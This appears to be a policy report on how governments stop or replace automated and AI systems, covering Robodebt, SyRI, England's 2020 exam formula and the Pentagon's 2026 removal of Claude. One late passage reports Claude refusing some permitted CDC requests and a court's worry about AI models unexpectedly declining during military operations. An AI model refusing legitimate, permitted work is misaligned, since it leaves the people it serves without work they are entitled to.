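The British government cancelled school exams in England in 2020 because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked schools for a grade and a ranking for each student, then adjusted the grades with a statistical formula to keep results in line with earlier years. The formula was not AI in the modern sense. Ofqual called its approach the fairest available in its *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020), a day before students received their A-level results. The formula had downgraded almost 40 percent of A-level grades.

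The government and Ofqual dropped the formula on 17 August (UK government, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*). Schools received revised A-level grades on 19 August, six days after the first ones (UK government, *Coronavirus COVID-19 cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020*, 2020). Each student kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

The switch was quick because schools had already submitted a grade for every student as an input to the formula. But nobody took over the formula's main job of keeping grading standards consistent, so on the ladder of removal, England ended the function. The proportion of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about 25 percent in 2019 to about 38 percent. Universities had to find room for more qualified students, and the government dropped its limits on student numbers.

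The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Municipalities and agencies requested it for particular neighbourhoods, and analysts checked the matches before passing them to investigators, who decided what to do. On 5 February 2020, in a case brought by civil rights organisations and a trade union, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life because nobody outside the government could properly check how the system worked. The government did not appeal, and investigators continued with their ordinary methods. They probably lost very little, since the newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any fraud.

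Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, also followed fixed rules. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six. The scheme would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing, and send a demand for repayment. People then had to prove they did not owe the money.

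The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone on 19 November 2019, eight days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. Stopping only required an instruction to staff, but repayment took much longer. In May 2020 the government said it would refund 470,000 debts. A judge later found that it had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. In June 2021 the court approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

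| | England's exam formula | SyRI | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the decision | 17 August 2020 | 5 February 2020 | 19 November 2019 |
| Who decided | Government and regulator together | A court | The government, with a court case pending |
| What took over | Teachers' grades, already collected | Ordinary investigations | Checks by staff, on far fewer cases |
| What remained to settle | University places | People did not know if they had been flagged | Refunds and compensation, for almost six years |

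### What made stopping feasible

Robodebt shows that staff capacity matters little to the decision to stop a system when its work can wait. Officials started about 20,000 debt reviews a year before the scheme, which raised the number to as many as 20,000 a week. Staff could not have checked debts by hand at that rate, but nobody lost a payment when the government collected less.

When the work could not wait, the agency needed another way to do it immediately. England had teachers' grades to use instead. Arkansas had to find and train assessors while people still needed care. In 2009, Indiana's governor cancelled IBM's $1.3 billion contract to process applications for food stamps and Medicaid, after complaints of lost documents and wrongful refusals. More than a million people relied on those benefits, so the state could not just shut the system down. It moved to a mix of automation and local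 caseworkers and kept IBM's main subcontractor.

SyRI was easy to remove partly because it only advised investigators, who still knew how to find and build a case without a risk score. Michigan, whose automated system had falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud, also returned decisions about fraud to staff, as a 2017 law required. Officials in Spokane, in Washington State, replaced their own tool for assessing defendants before trial with a simpler one that needed less data. Houston's school district stopped scoring its teachers with software and did not buy a replacement.

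How easy a system is to drop seems to depend less on its age than on how much else has come to rely on it. Ofqual could drop its formula more easily because the formula had produced only one set of results. SyRI's legal basis was almost six years old, but the system was still easy to drop because officials had used it in only a few neighbourhoods.

On this evidence, the benefits agency could switch off its fraud scores immediately. The fraud team would choose cases some other way, and claimants would still receive their money. The agency could not do the same with the AI that decides claims, because caseworkers cannot take over its work and claimants without savings cannot wait for payment.

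### What the lists leave out

Lists of cancelled systems leave out the ones that agencies wanted to cancel and could not. Suppose managers want to stop 20 systems that advise officials and 20 that run a whole service. If they succeed with 18 of the advisory systems and two of the service-running ones, a researcher will find 20 cancellations, nearly all of them easy. The 18 failed attempts to stop essential systems will probably not appear in the record, because the agencies renewed the contracts. Johnson and colleagues included systems still in use, but only ones with enough public documents to study.

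Cancellations that were not announced are missing too. The Los Angeles police suspended LASER, a programme for targeting suspects and places, in August 2018, but the public found out only the following spring. Official registers do not fill this gap. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries in Canada's federal AI register and found that they rarely explained how staff were trained to use the systems. A reader therefore usually cannot tell which departments still have people who could do the work without the system.

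Some cancellations do not last. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases because the owner had brought the system back, sometimes in another place or with one feature removed. One AI practitioner they surveyed had abandoned a chatbot for public assistance applications but expected to return to it if staff had more time. In the Netherlands, parliament passed a wider data-sharing law in 2024 that opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

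Most of the cancelled systems did one narrow job. A language model that drafts letters, summarises files and answers caseworkers' questions may be used in dozens of tasks, with no single output that a court could ban. Stopping such a model would probably be harder than the old cases suggest.

### Who can order a stop

Ministers, agency heads, regulators, courts, legislators and suppliers can all end a system, and an agency should know before a crisis which of them can act alone. In England's exam case, it was unclear who had made the decision. The government's announcement described a joint agreement, while Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, wrote that Ofqual, the regulator, had decided itself. Two days earlier, Ofqual had published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrawn them within hours.

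The benefits agency could treat suspending the AI and ending its use as separate decisions. A duty manager could switch it off for up to a week without asking anyone. A week's suspension would create a backlog of 16,000 claims, which the agency could clear in eight weeks with spare capacity of 2,000 claims a week, and nobody would wait more than about six days. The chief executive would decide on anything longer, and the minister would decide whether to end the system's use permanently. The project's sponsor should advise on these decisions but not make them.

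### Triggers agreed beforehand

A trigger is an event that obliges someone to suspend a system or to justify keeping it. The agency can set one for the AI's error rate, using the 1,000 claims its caseworkers decide by hand each week. If caseworkers and the AI normally disagree on 3 percent of these claims, the weekly figure would reach 4 percent or more by chance about twice a year, so 4 percent should lead to an investigation. It would reach 5 percent by chance only about once in 50 years, so 5 percent could lead to a suspension. If the true rate jumped to 6 percent, the weekly figure would have about a 90 percent chance of reaching 5 percent in the first week.

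An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If 2 percent of claimants have foreign payslips and the AI gets half of their claims wrong, overall disagreement rises only to about 4 percent. The agency would investigate, but the AI would keep refusing these claimants. The agency therefore needs separate limits for groups that the system might treat badly, as the Dutch childcare case suggests.

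When it crosses a limit, the agency could let the AI keep approving claims and have every refusal sent to a caseworker, instead of switching everything off. If the AI refuses a fifth of its claims, staff would receive 3,200 extra cases a week instead of 16,000. Some people would get money they were not due, and the agency would have to decide in advance how much of that to accept. England made a similar choice when it let students keep the higher grade.

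Legal triggers should take effect before a court rules. Government lawyers advised in 2014, five years before Robodebt stopped, that income averaging was inconsistent with Australian social security law. A rule could require that any such advice reach the chief executive within a week, and that the agency suspend the practice unless she explains in writing why it is lawful. Suitable triggers for the supplier include filing for bankruptcy, giving notice that it will retire the model, and refusing to give auditors access.

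Agencies can avoid a trigger for stopping a system by changing how they describe it. Around the April 2026 deadline for US agencies to make high-impact AI comply or stop using it, some removed the high-impact label from their inventory entries, according to FedScoop. The inventory lists 110 uses that officials presumed were high-impact and then decided were not. Some of those decisions may be right, but an agency that can relabel its own system can decide whether the trigger applies. An outside auditor should approve such changes.

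*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests sunset clauses for public-sector AI that makes decisions about people. A sunset clause ends the system on a fixed date unless someone renews it, which shifts the burden of argument from critics to the officials who want to keep it. The clause is of little use without a fallback, though. Ministers renewed the NHS data platform partly because they thought four months was too short to replace it.

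### Sunk cost and reputation

Money that an agency has already spent on a system should not affect whether it continues, because stopping will not bring the money back. Suppose the agency has spent £60 million on a new AI system, needs another £20 million to finish it, and now expects it to be worth only £15 million. The agency loses £60 million if it stops and £65 million if it finishes. Past spending is relevant only if it left something useful, such as clean data or trained staff, that lowers later costs.

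People find it harder to give up on a failing choice when they made it themselves. The psychologist Barry Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to allocate a company's research money between two divisions. Some chose a division to fund, learned that it had done badly, and then gave it an average of about $13 million out of a further $20 million. Students who learned of the same poor results after somebody else had made the first choice gave the division about $9 million. A minister who has defended a system in public has far more reason to persist than these students, who had no careers at stake.

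Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, had said that relying on teachers' assessments "degrades every single exam result" (Lough, 2020, *U-turn will mean A-level and GCSE teacher grades stand*). He adopted them anyway, after Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had done so. Their example probably made this easier, since he could no longer argue that using teachers' assessments was unworkable. Denmark's tax authority had no such example when it launched its debt-collection system despite known errors.

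Officials are sometimes more willing to stop a system if they can give a reason other than failure. The Los Angeles police chief said the force was dropping PredPol because of the pandemic's effect on its budget, while campaigners credited years of protest. The budget explanation may have helped the police to stop, but it gave other forces that used PredPol no reason to doubt the software.

Setting a date to evaluate a system makes it somewhat easier to stop, because officials can follow the result without admitting a mistake. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a program called PRECOBS, which predicted burglaries, and commissioned an outside review. In 2019, after about four years, the state decided not to continue. The police had never promised that the program would become permanent, and burglary investigations carried on as before.

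## Two removals carried out in 2025 and 2026

Most of the cancelled systems did work that could wait or that staff still knew how to do. Two recent removals were harder because the services had to keep running during the change. In September 2025 Britain's housing ministry moved Homes for Ukraine, a scheme that helps refugees find homes with British hosts, from Palantir's platform to its own software. In 2026 the US Defense Department stopped using Claude during a war with Iran. The British system stores and shares records and is not an AI model, but an agency that replaces AI also has to move data and retrain users.

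### Why the Pentagon dropped Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The Pentagon held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

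On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though the Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts.

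Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about parallel designations of Anthropic under different laws. On 27 August a judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, and blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejecting the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither court required the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

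### How a six-month limit became seven months

Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service on the day of the order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the next week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency with an up-to-date list of dependencies would have known them before the order. Staff who used Claude as a general assistant probably lost little more than some time.

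The Pentagon could not move that fast. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, and Claude was in use in the campaign. It mainly sorted and summarised large volumes of intelligence reports and found relevant information faster than an analyst could, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Until shortly before, it had been the only AI model approved for classified settings. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they might depend on one provider with no alternative (Fortune (2026)). On 17 March the department's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid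 AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

In a memo of 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave Pentagon units 180 days to phase out Anthropic's products, starting with systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Davies could exempt "mission-critical activities" for which "no viable alternative exists", but only in rare cases (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for managing the risk. This is sensible because a unit without a fallback has to say so in writing and explain how it will cope.

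The deadline then moved twice. Hegseth's six months ended on 27 August, and the first memo's 180 days ended on 2 September. A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The two memos are almost identical, but the second no longer calls Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk, probably because the California judge had temporarily blocked the designation a week earlier. The judge's order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

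On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His spoken estimate could refer to systems, users or tasks. In early October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The announcement came more than a month after Hegseth's original date, but about a week after the last official deadline. The removal took just over seven months.

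### Swapping the model and rebuilding the work

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". One reason is that the Pentagon had no records to export from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied the model, but other organisations ran it on their own systems. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a copy once it was in place. The contract terms on data that matter so much to the NHS would therefore have made little difference here.

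The work people had built around the model was much harder to replace. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained prompts and workflows developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Pentagon developers also stood to lose agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data.

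Users have to relearn their work too. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about the first weeks after a change of model. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers need a second look, and they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The benefits agency would face the same risk if it changed supplier. It could plant examples of the new model's typical errors in its caseworkers' review queue in the first weeks after the change.

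Every replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in Military Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. If Michael's 90 percent is right, most of the classified work moved faster than that, in a little over six months. The Pentagon was under pressure from a presidential order and a war, so it probably approved new models faster than usual. It also had many suppliers to choose from, since its agreements opened classified networks to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. An agency without that pressure should plan on Saunders's longer estimate.

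Many users did not want to change. Early in the phase-out, an official told Military Times that staff had in some cases gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Some people delayed giving up Claude because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a competitor or leave Claude in a way that would let them return quickly.

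The bet that the order would be reversed was reasonable. By April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and NASA had reportedly begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. White House officials were discussing further collaboration with the company. Staff are likely to be slow to carry out an order they expect to be reversed, especially when they think the tool works well.

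It is hard to tell whether the replacements were as good. Michael, who was defending his own decision, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster. Before the newer models arrived, an IT contractor had told Military Times that Grok often answered the same query inconsistently.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. But the official mainly complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, did not let staff build agents or connect the portal to their email. The Pentagon and Anthropic had never agreed on terms for putting Claude on that portal, so removing Claude did not cause these limits. The portal offered only Google's Gemini until the end of August, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent (2026),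 in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### Contractors and their certificates

Defence contractors had to certify that they no longer used Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. They first had to find out where they were using Claude, but software companies often build on one another's products without telling the final customer. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most vendors would find it very hard to certify their whole supply chain. A company might not know, for example, whether its software contained open-source code that Anthropic had written.

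Contractors also received the order late, because each level of the military wrote its own instructions before passing it down. The Air Force issued its order on 21 May, 49 days into the 180-day period that began in April. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, day 98. Contractors had until 1 August to find and report every use, and until 1 September to remove it. The laboratory set the September deadline four weeks before the 180 days ended to leave time for paperwork.

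Some contractors had heard earlier, but those who learned from the July notice had 54 of the 180 days left, and only 23 days to search. An agency that wants its contractors to remove a system should notify them directly on the first day. Requiring them to keep a list of the AI in their products from the start of the contract would be better still.

### Was Claude still in Maven in September?

Officials and anonymous sources disagree about Maven, the most important system. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported that several people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering the week before it announced the end of its use (*Problemy Pentagonu z AI*). They described Claude as part of Maven, where it and other language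 models helped to identify potential targets.

TVN24's report does not explicitly say that Claude was still running inside Maven that week. But Kahn, whom the BBC quoted, thought Claude had been hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated with Maven. She thought the late finish showed that such tools could not simply be plugged in and taken out.

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as moved. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* that the Marine Corps said as early as 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven, so different users probably left at different times. Palantir could have switched Maven's main functions to another model while some analysts kept using older workflows. Michael also estimated that a tenth of the classified work was still on Claude in September, which fits what the BBC's sources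 said about everything except Maven. On Maven itself, the evidence doesn't settle who is right. Michael was responsible for the move and had reason to describe it as finished, while the BBC's sources were anonymous.

An agency can avoid this kind of argument by defining "removed" before the removal starts. The benefits agency might count its old AI as removed once its logs contain no new claims for 30 days.

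Removing Claude did not make the Pentagon less dependent on Maven. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it, and that the first priority was to have several. But in March the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt Maven, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). The Pentagon can now choose between models more easily, but Maven, the platform it runs them on, would probably be much harder to replace than any of them.

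### Homes for Ukraine

The British government launched Homes for Ukraine in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and needed a system to handle sensitive personal and safeguarding records within weeks. Palantir supplied its platform first as a free pilot and later under paid contracts. Critics call cheap offers like this "land and expand". The ministry planned to switch systems in 2023 but dropped the plan.

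In summer 2024 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) started to build its own system. It wanted lower support costs and control of the data and code, according to MHCLG Digital's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026). The new system had to share data securely between central government, local councils and the devolved administrations. The team worked with a test group of councils to identify the features councils needed on the first day, and left out the rest. It then moved three years of records in phases, checking them several times. Over the summer before the launch it showed councils the new system in drop-in sessions, and also wrote guidance and set up phone support.

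The ministry launched the system in September 2025 and left its contract with the supplier. It says the change is already saving millions of pounds a year in running costs. Users have told the ministry that the new system is easier to navigate and makes safeguarding checks easier to complete. The ministry is preparing to bring in councils in Scotland and Wales, which had their own systems.

The ministry wrote this account of its own success and chose which comments to publish. The team says it had less than a year, but summer 2024 to September 2025 is at least 12 months, so it presumably did not count the early planning. Still, the main facts, that councils are using the new system and the old contract has ended, would be hard to exaggerate.

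The saving is plausible too. Suppose the ministry employed 25 people at £100,000 each a year. Fifteen months of building would cost about £3.1 million, and a saving of £2 million a year would repay that in about 19 months. This holds only if the £2 million is what remains after paying the team, which is staying together to improve the system.

### Which differences mattered

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Homes for Ukraine |
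|---|---|---|
| What the government replaced | One model, inside many systems | One data platform, for one scheme |
| Notice | Six months, by presidential order | A date the ministry chose |
| Who did the work | Palantir, other contractors and staff | The ministry's own team |
| Data to move | None from Anthropic | Three years of records |
| Cost | Rebuilding, new approvals and lost time | A new system, against yearly savings |
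| Time taken | Just over 7 months | 12 to 15 months |

The Pentagon's removal was far larger than the ministry's, yet it finished sooner. The most likely reason is that the Pentagon had to replace only the language model, while the ministry had to write a whole new platform. Several companies already sold models that could do roughly what Claude did, and Palantir kept the surrounding software running.

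Advance notice seems to explain the difference in disruption. Ministry staff could keep the old platform until the new one worked, though this meant running both for a time. Some Pentagon staff lost Claude before they had anything as good, so they went back to Excel. The reason for the change probably affected users' attitudes too. Councils received a system built around their complaints, while a dispute over contract terms forced Pentagon staff to give up a tool many of them preferred.

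Staff skills affected the speed of the removals less than they affected what each government had afterwards. The ministry now owns the code and employs people who can change it. The Pentagon has more suppliers than before, but it still needs Palantir to rebuild Maven if it drops another model. None of these explanations is certain, because there are only two cases and they differ in many ways.

The NHS's position is more like the ministry's, because it intends to replace a platform. The ministry needed at least a year to move one scheme, Homes for Ukraine, and didn't have to hold a tender. If the NHS starts its move only after the procurement and takes as long as the ministry did, it would still be moving in early 2030.

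### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Both governments decided to stop and then had months to prepare. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, which it restored on 1 July. Neither Anthropic nor its customers had chosen the date, so the withdrawal was an unplanned test for anyone who relied on the models.

The order would probably not have disabled a model that Anthropic had already installed on Pentagon networks, since the company cannot shut those copies down. An agency that rents a model over the internet is more exposed to a shutdown, because the supplier runs the model.

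Suppose the benefits agency had rented one of the two models and lost it for three weeks. Its backlog would have reached 48,000 claims and taken another 24 weeks to clear, but nobody would have waited more than 2.4 weeks longer than usual, within the agency's four-week limit. However, the agency could not have known on the first day how long the order would last, and switching to another model takes 70 days. If the order had stayed in force, the longest wait would have reached eight weeks, twice the limit, even if the agency had started switching immediately.

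With a standby model it had already tested, the agency would have avoided most of this. The order affected two models, so an agency that had kept its prompts working on an older Anthropic model might have switched to that within a day. A standby from a different supplier gives better protection, because the next order could cover every model a company makes.

A model can also disrupt a service by refusing requests while it is still running. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the government one. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority of the appeals court in Washington raised a similar concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Before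 depending on a model, an agency can test for refusals by running several thousand real cases through it and counting those it declines.

### Replacing a system and returning work to staff

The Pentagon and the housing ministry both took the fourth step on the ladder of removal, replacing a supplier or model. Neither returned the work to people. The Pentagon moved its intelligence analysis from Claude to other language models. The housing ministry changed only the software in which council staff recorded safeguarding checks for Homes for Ukraine, and the staff had been doing those checks all along.

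The two cases are therefore good evidence that governments can change AI suppliers, even for a service that cannot stop, but very weak evidence that they can do without AI. The Pentagon never had to find out how many intelligence reports its analysts could read without AI. Having eight suppliers would not help if Congress or a court prohibited the use of AI in choosing targets.

Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in March, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. If each target took an analyst two days, processing a thousand a day would take 2,000 analysts. That is only an illustration, since Montgomery did not say how much of the analysis Claude did. The military could also have considered fewer targets, much as Australia raised fewer debts after Robodebt, but commanders would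 regard that as lost service.

Replacing one AI model with another can make it harder to return the work to staff later. An analyst who moves from Claude to ChatGPT keeps working in the same way and gets no more practice working without AI. If the Pentagon can change models easily, it has less reason to pay for analysts who can manage without one. Similarly, a good standby model would make the benefits agency's 100 protected posts harder to fund.

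The staff's return to Excel was the closest the Pentagon came to testing its manual fallback. Their managers could have measured how long searches took without Claude and how often the answers were right. They could still get those figures by switching off the replacement models in a drill.
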